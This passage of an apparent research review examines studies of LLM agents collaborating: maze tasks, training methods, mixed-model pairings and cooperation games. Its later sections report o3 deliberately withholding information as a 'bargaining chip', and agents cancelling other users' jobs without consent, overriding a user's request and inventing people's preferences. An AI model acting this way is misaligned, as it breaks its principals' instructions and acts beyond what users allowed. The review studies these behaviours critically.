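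An agent can also follow the sourcing instruction fully and still report false information. The copy of Claude that misread its own street map could have labelled every false wall as coming from its own view.

### How large is the improvement?

The paper gives two figures for the gain in the pairs' scores. The gain is 0.079 in the main results but only 0.037 (from 0.402 to 0.439) in an appendix, which covers the 31 tasks with runs both with and without the instructions. The missing 32nd task can't explain the difference because, if each task counts equally, its score would have had to rise by about 1.4, and scores only go up to 1. The two figures must therefore come from different rollouts or different ways of averaging, but Sun and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

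The difference matters for the headline result. If a gain of 0.079 closes 38% of the gap, the gap is about 0.21, and a gain of 0.037 would close only about 18% of it.

Sun and colleagues don't name the models in this experiment either. The starting score of 0.402 is well below the average of about 0.62 for self-pairs of all eleven models, which suggests the experiment used weaker models. The instructions may help strong models less, since they have less room to improve.

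The agents improved while taking fewer turns. The average conversation fell from 18.2 to 15.9 turns, and on one maze variant it fell from 65.9 to 21.4. But the agents wrote 43% more text in total, so some of the gain could come from writing out more reasoning. A useful control would be instructions that demand equally long messages but don't mention the partner. The original instructions are still worth trying with a weak pair because they require no training, and the experiment most supports keeping the one about re-checking.

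### Disagreeing with a partner

Re-checking is useful only if an agent objects when it finds a mistake. Davidson and colleagues found disagreements in a little over half of their labelled maze rollouts. They separate disputes about facts, such as whether a cell is a wall, from disputes about coordinates or strategy. In the reference case of their statistical model, a pair of medium-strength language models, about three-quarters of the rollouts with a disagreement involved a dispute about facts. Just under a third involved coordinates or strategy, and some involved both.

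The odds of disagreement were 0.60 times as high in self-pairs as in comparable mixed pairs. For example, if a mixed pair disagreed in 60% of its rollouts, a comparable self-pair would disagree in about 47%. When self-pairs did disagree, they were about as likely as mixed pairs to argue over coordinates or strategy. Such disputes were more common when the second speaker was a strong model, but the two labelling models agreed only moderately on which disputes were about coordinates or strategy (kappa = 0.48).

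A low rate of disagreement can have opposite causes. When agents disagreed, the odds that they disputed facts were about 40% lower if either a strong or a weak model opened the conversation than if a medium-strength model did. Davidson and colleagues suggest that strong models leave less room for confusion, while weak models are less inclined to object. Counting disagreements alone would therefore be a poor process measure.

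Handling a disagreement well can keep a rollout from failing. In one conversation, Grok-3-mini proposed a correct move from (1,2) to (2,2), but Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly objected and suggested going back. Grok-3-mini defended the move by going over what the two maps showed, then asked whether Gemini agreed. Gemini recognised its mistake, and they continued. In another rollout, one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed a route that jumped between cells that weren't adjacent, and the other copy caught the error.

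Objecting can also spread an error. In a conversation with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash misread its own map and treated cell (3,2) as open. When GPT-4.1 shared its map, Gemini objected with a false correction, which GPT-4.1 accepted while urging caution. Firmness alone would not have helped, since the agent that insisted was wrong. Grok-3-mini did better because it checked the maps again.

In the maze, a mistaken objection often uses up only a few messages, while a wrong move into a wall ends the game, so it makes sense to object when in doubt. But Davidson and colleagues analysed when agents disagree, not whether conversations with more challenges succeed more often. Researchers could measure the value of challenging directly by inserting a known wrong move into a conversation and seeing how often the model objects. They would also need to insert correct moves, because otherwise a model that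 objects to everything would get a perfect score.

### Training agents to ask and answer

Instructions have to be repeated in every conversation, whereas training could make the same behaviour a habit. Peng and colleagues trained three small open models on their sorting game by having them imitate 1,000 solutions from a planning program. Some agents learned only to volunteer clues. Others learned to ask for clues and to share them when asked, and a third group could do both. These are the success rates when the agents wrote out their reasoning before each action:

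| Model | Volunteering only | Asking and answering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 56.7% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.0% | 39.3% | 44.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.0% | 52.3% | 29.7% |

All three models did better when they could ask for clues than when they could only volunteer them. Agents that volunteered clues had to guess what their partner needed, and they often guessed wrong. When Llama-3.1 agents could only volunteer, 79% of the messages sharing a clue were redundant, compared with under 1% when agents shared clues only on request. This fits Sun and colleagues' experiment, in which the asking instruction helped. Being able to both ask and volunteer isn't always an advantage, as Llama-3-8B's results show.

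Success rates fell on puzzles larger than those in training. With seven or eight objects instead of four to six, agents that could both ask for and volunteer information succeeded 31.0% of the time. A program that filtered out actions that broke the rules or contradicted known clues raised this to 76.0%, a much larger gain than most of the differences in communication produced.

Peng and colleagues also tested the agents, with the same filter, on games with people, a kind of partner the agents had not trained with. Pairs of a person and an agent that could both ask and volunteer finished 92.2% of their games. But pairs with a silent agent finished 91.1%, so the high success rate doesn't show that the trained communication worked with new partners. Agents that could only volunteer did worse, finishing 77.8% of their games with people.

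### Rewarding useful messages

Another approach is to reward agents for each useful message instead of having them copy solutions. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind *CollabSim*) does this with a method called CoSIR. Teams of two to four copies of a model choose among four options, each rated poor, average or good on five attributes. Each copy sees only some of the ratings, and the best option is the one with the highest total.

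The game is simple enough for a program to calculate how likely each option is to be the best, given what an agent knows. The program then measures how far the team is from recognising the right one:

```
team surprisal = − Σ log₂ P(correct option | what agent i knows)
```

The sum runs over all the agents, and a lower value is better. Suppose an agent shares a rating that raises the probability two teammates each assign to the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2. Surprisal falls by one bit for each teammate, so the message is worth two bits before some adjustments. Repeating a rating that everyone already has earns nothing. A question earns credit according to how much a truthful answer would reduce the team's surprisal. Invented ratings incur a penalty even if they are correct. Agents also earn a separate reward for using what they hear in their own calculations.

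Training took about 15 hours per model. Chen and colleagues then tested the models on seven other sets of tasks, including the tasks from Sun and colleagues and the sorting game from Peng and colleagues. For comparison, they trained the same models in the same game but rewarded only the team's final choice.

| Model | Seven-task average, untrained | Trained on final result only | Trained with CoSIR | Sun and colleagues' tasks, untrained | Sun and colleagues' tasks, CoSIR |
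|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 | 35.5 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 | 17.4 | 22.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 | 5.4 | 8.2 |

The average gain is only about four points, but each model improved on all seven sets. CoSIR produced larger average gains than rewarding only the final result, which suggests that feedback on individual messages helps. Qwen3-8B gained most on group decisions in which each agent holds a private fact, rising from 64.2% to 75.0%. On Sun and colleagues' tasks, Qwen3-8B's gain of 3.3 points is smaller than the standard error of the difference over four runs, so it could easily be chance. Qwen3-4B's gain of 4.8 points is more than twice its standard error.

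The trained agents behaved differently in ways that match the four steps. In the group decisions, copies of Qwen3-8B shared 74.3% of their private facts, up from 68.5%, and shared more of them in their first message. In conversations from three sets of tasks, a judge found that cases of ignoring a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%, and cases of missing or incomplete checking from 51.3% to 45.9%.

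One of the printed conversations shows how agents can check each other's work when they share their data. Four agents had to count how often the word "delta" appeared in their combined lists. One trained agent wrongly reported that it had none, but it also listed its words. A teammate saw two deltas in the list and correctly changed the total to five. The untrained agents shared only their counts, so they couldn't catch each other's mistakes, and they settled on 18 although there were only 16 words.

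Other habits didn't improve. The judge found repeated steps in about 85% of conversations both before and after training, and agents more often failed to recognise when to stop (22.4%, up from 18.5%).

Chen and colleagues report the pairs' scores on Sun and colleagues' tasks but not matching solo scores, so we can't calculate whether the collaboration gap shrank. The models' results on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions changed by less than one point after training, which makes a general improvement in problem-solving less likely. Running the trained models alone on the same collaborative tasks would settle the question.

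The larger uncertainty is whether the training helps with unfamiliar partners. In CoSIR, one model plays every member of the team, and Chen and colleagues report no tests with a different language model as a teammate. Earlier game-playing agents that learned together often did badly with outsiders. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that independently developed language model agents also struggle to coordinate, even in very simple settings. They attribute this largely to the agents' limited understanding of the coordination problem and poor reasoning about what their partner believes. A simple first test would be to pair Qwen3-8B with a Gemma model that hasn't had the training, and compare the pair's results before and after Qwen3-8B is trained.

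## Pairing different models

A self-pair tests a model with a partner that reads maps, names cells and makes mistakes the same way it does. To see how the model does with other partners, researchers fill in a table with a row for each model that speaks first and a column for each model that speaks second. These are Davidson and colleagues' partial-credit scores for four models in the split maze:

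| Speaks first | Grok-3-mini second | Gemini 2.5 Flash second | Claude Sonnet 4 second | GPT-4.1 second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The self-pairs run down the diagonal, and each mixed pair appears twice, once on each side. Comparing those two cells shows the effect of speaking order. For example, Grok-3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 score 0.90 when Grok opens the conversation and 0.76 when Claude does. Comparing a mixed pair with its members' self-pairs shows whether either model does better with a copy of itself.

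Each score has a margin of error between 0.04 and 0.08. If two scores have margins m₁ and m₂, their difference has a margin of about √(m₁² + m₂²). For Grok and Claude, that margin is 0.07, so the difference of 0.14 is probably real. Small differences mean little, however. The paper reports scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash paired with GPT-4.1 in two tables. When Gemini opens, the score is 0.68 in one table and 0.63 in the other.

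Testing a model only with a copy of itself can badly misrepresent how well it collaborates. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 0.48 with its own copy, the lowest of the four models, but 0.90 with Grok-3-mini when Grok opens, which equals Grok's score with its own copy. Part of the reason is that the grading program marked down copies of Claude that split up. A partner that proposes the next move would also end the loops in which two copies of Claude keep asking each other for confirmation.

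Pairing a model with itself can also overstate how well it collaborates. When each is paired with its own copy, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.76. With the much weaker Flash-Lite as the second speaker, Pro scores 0.54 and Flash scores 0.71. Davidson and colleagues point out that Pro writes short messages. Another copy of Pro could work with them, but Flash-Lite seems to have needed more explanation.

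### Who speaks first

The pair of o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scores 0.77 when o3 starts and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini starts, and the rate of full success falls from 52% to 31%. The choice of starting model makes a larger difference for Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. They score 0.74 and succeed in 63% of rollouts when Grok-3-mini starts, compared with 0.42 and 18% when GPT-4.1-mini starts.

This pattern is common but not universal. Davidson and colleagues report results for both starting orders in 33 mixed pairs. Partial credit was higher in 25 pairs when the stronger model started, lower in six and equal in two, where the stronger model is the one that scores higher when paired with its own copy. About ten of the 25 differences exceed their margin of error, while none of the six reversals does. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1 are a clear exception on full success. They succeeded in 54% of rollouts when GPT-4.1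 started and 36% when GPT-5-mini did, even though GPT-5-mini does far better than GPT-4.1 when each is paired with its own copy.

Even with the better order, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini score below the 0.88 that two copies of o3 achieve. Davidson and colleagues find this surprising, because both agents must approve every move and o3 could refuse a bad one. But o3 sees only half the cells and relies on its partner to describe the rest, so its veto is of little use if that description is wrong.

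Two weak models can also do worse together than each does with its own copy. The paper's example is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which scores 0.36 with its own copy, and GPT-4.1-mini, which scores 0.39. Together they score 0.32 or 0.28, depending on which one starts. However, the mixed pair reached the goal more often, in 10% or 7% of rollouts, compared with 4% and 1% for the self-pairs. GPT-4.1-mini with Grok-3 is a more convincing case. Grok-3 scores 0.41 with its own copy, but the mixed pair scores 0.16 and never reaches the goal when GPT-4.1-mini starts. When Grok-3 starts, the pair scores 0.42 and reaches the goal in 26% of rollouts.

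Davidson and colleagues also suggest that models have an affinity for their own family, since Flash-Lite improves greatly when paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with GPT-4.1. But Gemini 2.5 Flash is the better partner for most models in the table above, so its strength could explain the difference just as well. A fair test would need two equally strong partners, one from the same family and one from outside it.

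### Copying the first speaker

The opening matters a lot, even though either agent can change course in its next message. Davidson and colleagues propose that this is because the second speaker imitates the first speaker's style. In one transcript, GPT-4.1-mini opens by saying roughly where the start and goal are and suggesting a move to the right. It gives no coordinates and doesn't share its map. When o3 opens a conversation, it copies out everything it can see, but here it agrees to the move, introduces row and column numbers, mentions a few open cells nearby and proposes another step to the right. It never asks for GPT-4.1-mini's map or sends its own in full, so the two agents continue one step at a time.

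Imitation also works in the other direction. In one conversation, o3 opened with a full copy of its map, and GPT-4.1-mini replied in o3's coordinates and went through the cells o3 had asked about, including a wall that blocked the way straight down. GPT-4.1-mini rarely did this when paired with a copy of itself. The contents were still unreliable despite the better format. Both agents described cell (1,1) as hidden, which is impossible if the maze is split properly, so at least one had misread its map.

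Across many more conversations, the models also tended to adjust the length of their messages to their partner's. Copying helped the Glasgow students arrive at a shared scheme, but it led o3 to adopt a scheme worse than its own.

The transcripts suggest that imitation could cause the ordering effect, but they don't establish that it does. The first speaker also proposes the first move, and a poor early move could lower the pair's score regardless of the partner's style. To separate these explanations, researchers could replace GPT-4.1-mini's opening with an empty greeting and let o3 speak next. If o3 then shared its map as usual and the score recovered, the content of the weak opening would explain the low score, rather than o3's place in the order.

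### Letting a strong model write the opening

If the opening is so important, a developer might pay for a strong model to write it and use a cheaper model for the rest. Davidson and colleagues call this relay inference. They imagine a company whose agent must work with another company's agent, which runs on a cheap, weak model. The first company controls only which model its own agent uses, and when.

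They tested two ways of using o3, with either GPT-4.1-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the weak model. In the first, o3 starts the conversation with the weak model, and after a set number of turns a second copy of the weak model replaces o3. In the second, two copies of the weak model start, and o3 later replaces one of them. The replacement sees the conversation so far and continues it. They ran at least 100 rollouts for each combination.

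| Handover after | Messages o3 has written, if it opens | Messages the weak copies have written, if o3 comes late |
|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 1 | 2 |
| 4 turns | 2 | 4 |
| 6 turns | 3 | 6 |
| 8 turns | 4 | 8 |

The paper plots the scores for these handovers without printing their values. Both weak models improved greatly when o3 opened. A handover after two turns was enough to close much of the gap, so most of the benefit came from a single message. Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39 with no help, compared with 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini when o3 opened and stayed to the end.

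Switching to o3 worked less well the longer the weak copies had been talking. After four turns, o3 struggled to bring the score back up, and after six or eight it had more to repair. Davidson and colleagues conclude that a strong model is more useful for starting a collaboration than for rescuing one.

The opening result is good evidence that early messages affect success, because the researchers changed who wrote them and kept the later agents the same. o3 had seen only its own half of the map when it wrote the first message, so it couldn't have handed over a complete solution. The result for late rescues is harder to interpret. If the weak copies have already agreed to step into a wall, the attempt has failed before o3 takes over. Counting only the rollouts that o3 could still have won would show how much of the decline comes from bad habits rather than bad moves.

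It is also unclear whether a strong model has to write the opening message. A short program could number the rows and columns, copy out the half-map and ask the partner to do the same. If weak models improved as much after that message as after o3's, developers could get the benefit at almost no extra cost. The program would probably work less well outside the maze, where an agent has to judge which of many facts its partner needs.

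### Above the midpoint

Sun and colleagues tested mixed pairs on their 32 tasks. They combined GPT-4.1-nano, whose self-pair averages 0.352, with each of three strong models and ran both speaking orders, which gives six configurations:

| Strong model | Its self-pair | Midpoint with GPT-4.1-nano | Strong model first | GPT-4.1-nano first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.64 | 0.706 | 0.756 |
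| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.61 | 0.731 | 0.732 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.58 | 0.728 | 0.718 |

All six configurations scored 0.06 to 0.15 above the midpoint, which is the average of the two models' self-pair scores, so a strong partner helps GPT-4.1-nano more than GPT-4.1-nano hurts the strong partner.

Sun and colleagues describe this as a pull towards the stronger member, but the scores hardly depend on how strong that member is. GPT-5 scores 0.13 higher than DeepSeek when each is paired with itself, but only 0.008 higher when each is paired with GPT-4.1-nano, averaged over both orders. The extra ability of the best models seems to go largely unused with a partner this weak. Three strong models and one weak one are too few to tell whether this holds generally.

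Speaking order also matters much less here than in the maze. It makes almost no difference for Claude and DeepSeek, but GPT-5's pair does better when the weak model starts. Many of these tasks don't require step-by-step agreement, so a poor opening may be easier to repair. Opposite effects in different kinds of task could also cancel out in the averages.

Models may communicate more when paired with a different model. Sun and colleagues found that mixed pairs asked each other for specific facts more often than self-pairs did on spatial and relational tasks. *GPTNT* (2026) reports a similar tendency in a real-time bomb-disposal game, in which one agent handles the bomb and another acts as the expert. On average, models spent more of the game sending messages when their partner was a different model, though for some models this held in only one of the two roles. Neither result shows that the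 extra communication raised the score, but both suggest that a self-pair can misrepresent how much a model will ask or explain.

Other tests give different results for how mixed teams compare with single-model teams. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one Grok 3 Mini agent in Hanabi teams with one to four copies of o4-mini. In single-model teams, the two models average 14.9 and 11.3 points. The mixed teams scored in between, whereas older game-playing agents usually do much worse with unfamiliar teammates. In the survival game ALEM, however, mixed teams coordinated worse than the average of their members' single-model teams.

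### Below the best member?

Sun and colleagues also report that every mixed pair scores below its best member. The meaning of this result depends on how a member is scored. Their formal definition uses a model's score when working alone with all the information, but their table of mixed pairs uses the model's score when paired with itself.

Comparing a mixed pair's score with the strong model's self-pair score shows how much a developer would gain by replacing the weak partner with a second copy of the strong model. Comparing it with the solo score shows how much the developer would gain by giving one agent everything, which may be impossible if the information has to stay divided.

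Using the solo scores, as the definition requires, strengthens the claim for four of the six configurations. GPT-5 scores 0.994 alone and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 0.945. The shortfall grows from about 0.14 to 0.21 for Claude, and from 0.18 to 0.24 for GPT-5 when GPT-4.1-nano starts. The paper doesn't give an overall solo score for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did better in a self-pair than alone on constraint tasks. Its solo average would have to be below about 0.73 to overturn the claim, which seems unlikely given its self-pair average of 0.802.

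The paper goes on to divide each pair's score between its members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out what a group earns. It takes each order in which the members could join, records how much the total rises when a member arrives, and averages the results. For two members:

```
share of member 1 = ½ × (v₁ + v₁₂ − v₂)
```

Here v₁ and v₂ are the members' own scores and v₁₂ is the pair's score. When GPT-4.1-nano starts, GPT-5's share is ½ × (0.932 + 0.756 − 0.352), or 0.668, and GPT-4.1-nano's is 0.088. Each share is lower than that model's own score, which Sun and colleagues present as evidence of the performance lost by collaborating.

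In fact, almost any result would have produced it. Subtracting a member's own score from its share gives

```
share of member 1 − v₁ = ½ × (v₁₂ − v₁ − v₂)
```

This is negative whenever the pair scores less than the sum of its members' scores. The scores of GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano add up to 1.284, but no pair can score more than 1, so each would have "lost" 0.142 even if the two had solved every task perfectly. The sums for the other two pairs, 1.221 and 1.154, are also above 1, so the average shares had to be below the members' own scores however well the agents worked together.

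The formula also subtracts the same amount from both members, 0.264 each in the GPT-5 example, so it can't support the paper's claim that the stronger partner loses more. Shapley values make sense for two firms' profits, which can be added together, but when two agents each solve the same puzzle, the total is still one solved puzzle.

### What to report when the partner is unknown

A tester who doesn't know the future partner can borrow the approach that Stone and colleagues proposed for ad hoc teamwork and compare candidates with the same set of partners. The maze scores allow a small version of this for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, with Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash as partners:

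| Candidate | Self-pair | Opens, with Grok | Opens, with Gemini | Second, with Grok | Second, with Gemini | Average with partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

GPT-4.1 scores higher than Claude when each model is paired with itself, but Claude scores higher with both of the other partners, in both orders. Claude's average is 0.10 higher, and that difference is about twice its margin of error. The self-pair score is still worth reporting separately, but including it in the average would mix the effects of familiar and unfamiliar partners.

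The tester should report the score for each pairing and identify the worst partner, because an average can hide large differences. As the second speaker, Grok-3 scores 0.87 with Grok-4, 0.77 with Grok-3-mini, 0.47 with GPT-4.1 and 0.16 with GPT-4.1-mini. Its average of 0.57 is a poor guide to its score with any of them. The tester should also report scores for speaking first and second separately, so that a developer who can choose the order knows which is better. Finally, the tester should report full success alongside partial credit, because the two measures give conflicting results for Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini.

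A complete table of pairings for 11 models has 121 cells, which at 50 rollouts per cell takes 6,050 rollouts per task. A fixed panel of four partners, tested in both orders, needs only 400 rollouts per candidate. The panel should include both weak and strong models, from several developers. If the developer has adjusted the candidate's instructions to suit some of these partners, the reported scores should come from other partners.

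## Models that could cooperate but do not

In the maze and most of the other tasks so far, both agents had the same goal, and researchers mostly treated failure as a lack of skill. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses a game built to test whether some models can help their partners but don't.

### A game in which helping is free

Ten copies of one model act as agents working for the same imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each agent starts with a different set of the company's 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces, most of which other agents usually hold. A public directory lists who has what. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times. It earns $10,000 for each task it submits and then gets a new one.

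An agent loses nothing by sending a piece, and it keeps its own copy. It also earns nothing, so a purely selfish agent would have no reason to share or to withhold. But every agent is instructed to cooperate and maximise total revenue, and the best way to do that is to send every piece that another agent asks for.

To find out how much a fully cooperative team could achieve, Yadav and colleagues wrote a program that asks every holder for every missing piece, sends whatever anyone requests and submits each task as soon as possible. A task takes two rounds, so the expected total is

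```
10 agents × 2 tasks × (20 rounds / 2) = 200 tasks
```

The program actually completed 204 tasks, because pieces become easier to find as copies of them spread. A model's score is the number of tasks its ten copies complete, as a percentage of 204. o3 completed an average of 34.4 tasks over five runs, a score of 17%. It truthfully answered about 60% of requests, so the score does not measure how often it helped. The weaker o3-mini scored 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 79%.

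Scores barely correlated (r = 0.16) with the models' ratings in Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences. But with only eight models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so capability and cooperation could still be strongly linked. The evidence is clearer that a capable model can do very badly at a simple cooperative task.

### Automating half of the exchange

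Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program makes all the requests, and the agents decide whether to answer them. In the other, the agents make the requests, and a program answers every one truthfully. In both versions, the agents still submit their own tasks. The table shows each model's score as a percentage of the 204 tasks.

| Model | Ordinary game | Program makes requests | Program answers requests |
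|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest case of a lack of skill. It does well when it only has to answer and submit, but poorly when it has to work out what to ask for. o3 does better when it has to work out what to ask for than when it only has to answer and submit, so it evidently can identify what it needs and submit its tasks. The study concludes that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini fail mainly because they do not cooperate.

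That conclusion is doubtful for o3-mini. It truthfully answered 94.6% of requests in the ordinary game, so it doesn't seem unwilling to cooperate. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the program made the requests for the agents, although giving agents less to do shouldn't make a team worse. The program asked for every missing piece in every round, and the number of messages may have hurt performance. GPT-5-mini's score also halved in this version.

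When the program makes the requests, unsubmitted work can lower the score, as can withheld information. In that version, o3 submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it held all four pieces, compared with 100% when the program answered, so some of its loss came from finished work it didn't submit. The instructions include a warning that agents can alter a piece's value and that altered pieces reduce revenue, so the copies may have distrusted what they received, but the study doesn't test this.

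### Bargaining chips

The agents also wrote private notes in each round. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of them for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's notes and 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, but in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One of o3's notes describes a piece as "a great bargaining chip", which makes the withholding look deliberate.

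In another note, o3 wrote, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need," which suggests it believed that it would lose a piece by sending it. This would be an understandable mistake, because the printed instructions use the word "transfer" without specifying that the sender keeps a copy. An agent could learn this only by noticing that pieces it had sent were still on its list. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated well with the same instructions, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. Still, the possible misunderstanding weakens the claim that o3 withheld information it knew it could share without losing anything.

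The instructions may also have encouraged competition. They include a "Revenue Board" that lists every agent's earnings in dollars and marks which earnings are the agent's own, so the paper's statement that the game has no financial framing is hard to accept. In the maze, where partners succeed or fail together, o3 shared its whole map in its first message without being asked.

### Instructions, bonuses and hidden earnings

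Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. They gave agents step-by-step instructions to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit at once. Separately, they paid agents a $1,000 bonus for each piece they truthfully sent. They also hid the other agents' earnings, public system messages and the agent's own earlier notes from each agent. The table shows the average number of tasks completed.

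| Model | No change | Step-by-step instructions | Bonus for sharing | Hidden earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 | 162.8 | 161.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 | 125.8 | 112.2 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 | 137.3 | 118.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 64.4 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
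| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 25.2 |

The study concludes that instructions help models that lack skill, while bonuses help models that fail to cooperate. o3 fits this well, since its output nearly tripled with the bonus. This is the best evidence in the study that a model could have helped more than it did. GPT-5-mini doesn't fit. It did almost perfectly when the program answered requests, which suggests that it has the skill, yet it gained more from the instructions than from the bonus. Gemini 2.5 Flash most clearly lacks skill, but it gained only about 13 tasks from the instructions, which is within the margin of error.

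Hiding the earnings more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output, although 25 tasks is still very few. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. Because this remedy hid three things at once, we can't tell whether any improvement came from reducing competition.

### When each agent serves a different user

All ten agents in that game had the same instructions. Agents that work for different people may have good reasons not to give way to each other. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user has their own agent with a single "coordinator" that serves everyone. They used four settings:

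- **Token budget.** Between 4 and 16 researchers want to run AI jobs overnight, but their shared budget can't cover them all.
- **Code release.** Four programmers each want a fix included before a deadline. They share one or two machines for testing, which can't test every fix in time.
- **Clinic.** Between 17 and 52 agents each deal with a caller. To book an urgent patient on a full calendar, an agent has to move a routine patient and find them another appointment.
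- **Group order.** The assistants of 4, 8 or 16 people arrange one food order, restaurant booking or trip, and one person has a special request.

They tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol and Terra) and one Qwen model (Qwen3.8-max), though not every model took part in every setting. There were 77 scenarios, and all except the three code releases make up a benchmark called MAMUBench. These are the results for the two Claude models when team members could send each other messages:

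| Setting | Measure | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished jobs, relative to the best plan | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | Value of included fixes, relative to the best plan | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
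| Group order | Special request honoured | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

The coordinator did better in every setting. The agents in a team don't share a goal, so the difference isn't a collaboration gap in the usual sense. In the token-budget setting, the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone, while each team agent heard only from its own user. A low group score can therefore come from agents doing what their users asked. The clinic comparison may also favour the coordinator slightly, because the researchers selected scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle.

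Some of the loss in the clinic occurs because information is split between agents. When each urgent patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol's team succeeded with 93% of these patients and its coordinator with 97%. When the facts came in several calls to different agents, the team's rate fell to 57%, but the coordinator's fell only to 93%.

### Stalling, overriding and unsupported claims

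In one token-budget scenario, four researchers have jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but their budget is 100 million. One of them says her jobs can wait until Friday. All the jobs start automatically, so unless an agent stops some of them early, the budget runs out when they are about a third done and nothing finishes.

Agents in larger teams were less likely to act. The share of agents that ever tried to change a job fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not be the only cause. Lower scores in larger teams were associated with lower participation, later starts and especially with more spending on jobs that never finished.

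Some agents intervened too freely. On average, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or paused other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per rollout. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Rollouts with such interference usually had higher scores, because some jobs had to be stopped. A group can therefore score well even when its agents do things that individual users would object to.

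Assistants also interfered in the group orders. In one scenario, Darius has coeliac disease and has asked the group not to spend its budget on specially certified gluten-free dishes for him. Two cheaper side dishes are enough for his dinner. Ordering him an expensive certified dish overrides his request, even if it seems kind. At least one such override occurred in 65% to 77% of team rollouts, depending on the model. The count includes edits by assistants that hadn't yet seen the request, so it doesn't measure deliberate disregard.

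The assistants also made unsupported claims about people, such as stating a preference that nobody had expressed. A judge, also Opus 5, found at least one such claim in 58% of rollouts with Opus 5 teams and 53% with Sonnet 5 teams. Paliskara and colleagues didn't check the judge against human labels. They don't report the rate for coordinators, so we can't tell whether working in a team makes such claims more common. They also don't show that the claims or the overrides caused the low scores.

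### Leaders, priorities and unread messages

For the token budget, the researchers added a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Leaders raised the Claude teams' scores at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. But the researchers also told every leader to put the budget where it would do the most good, so the gains may have come from having clear priorities rather than from having a leader.

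The code releases allow a better comparison. These are the results for the hardest scenario, in which the four programmers share one testing machine:

| Team | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 65% | 55% |
| Leader without guidance | 38% | 44% |
| No leader, but agents know the release manager's priorities | 97% | 67% |
| The same, with a rule that the lowest-priority fix drops out | 83% | 95% |

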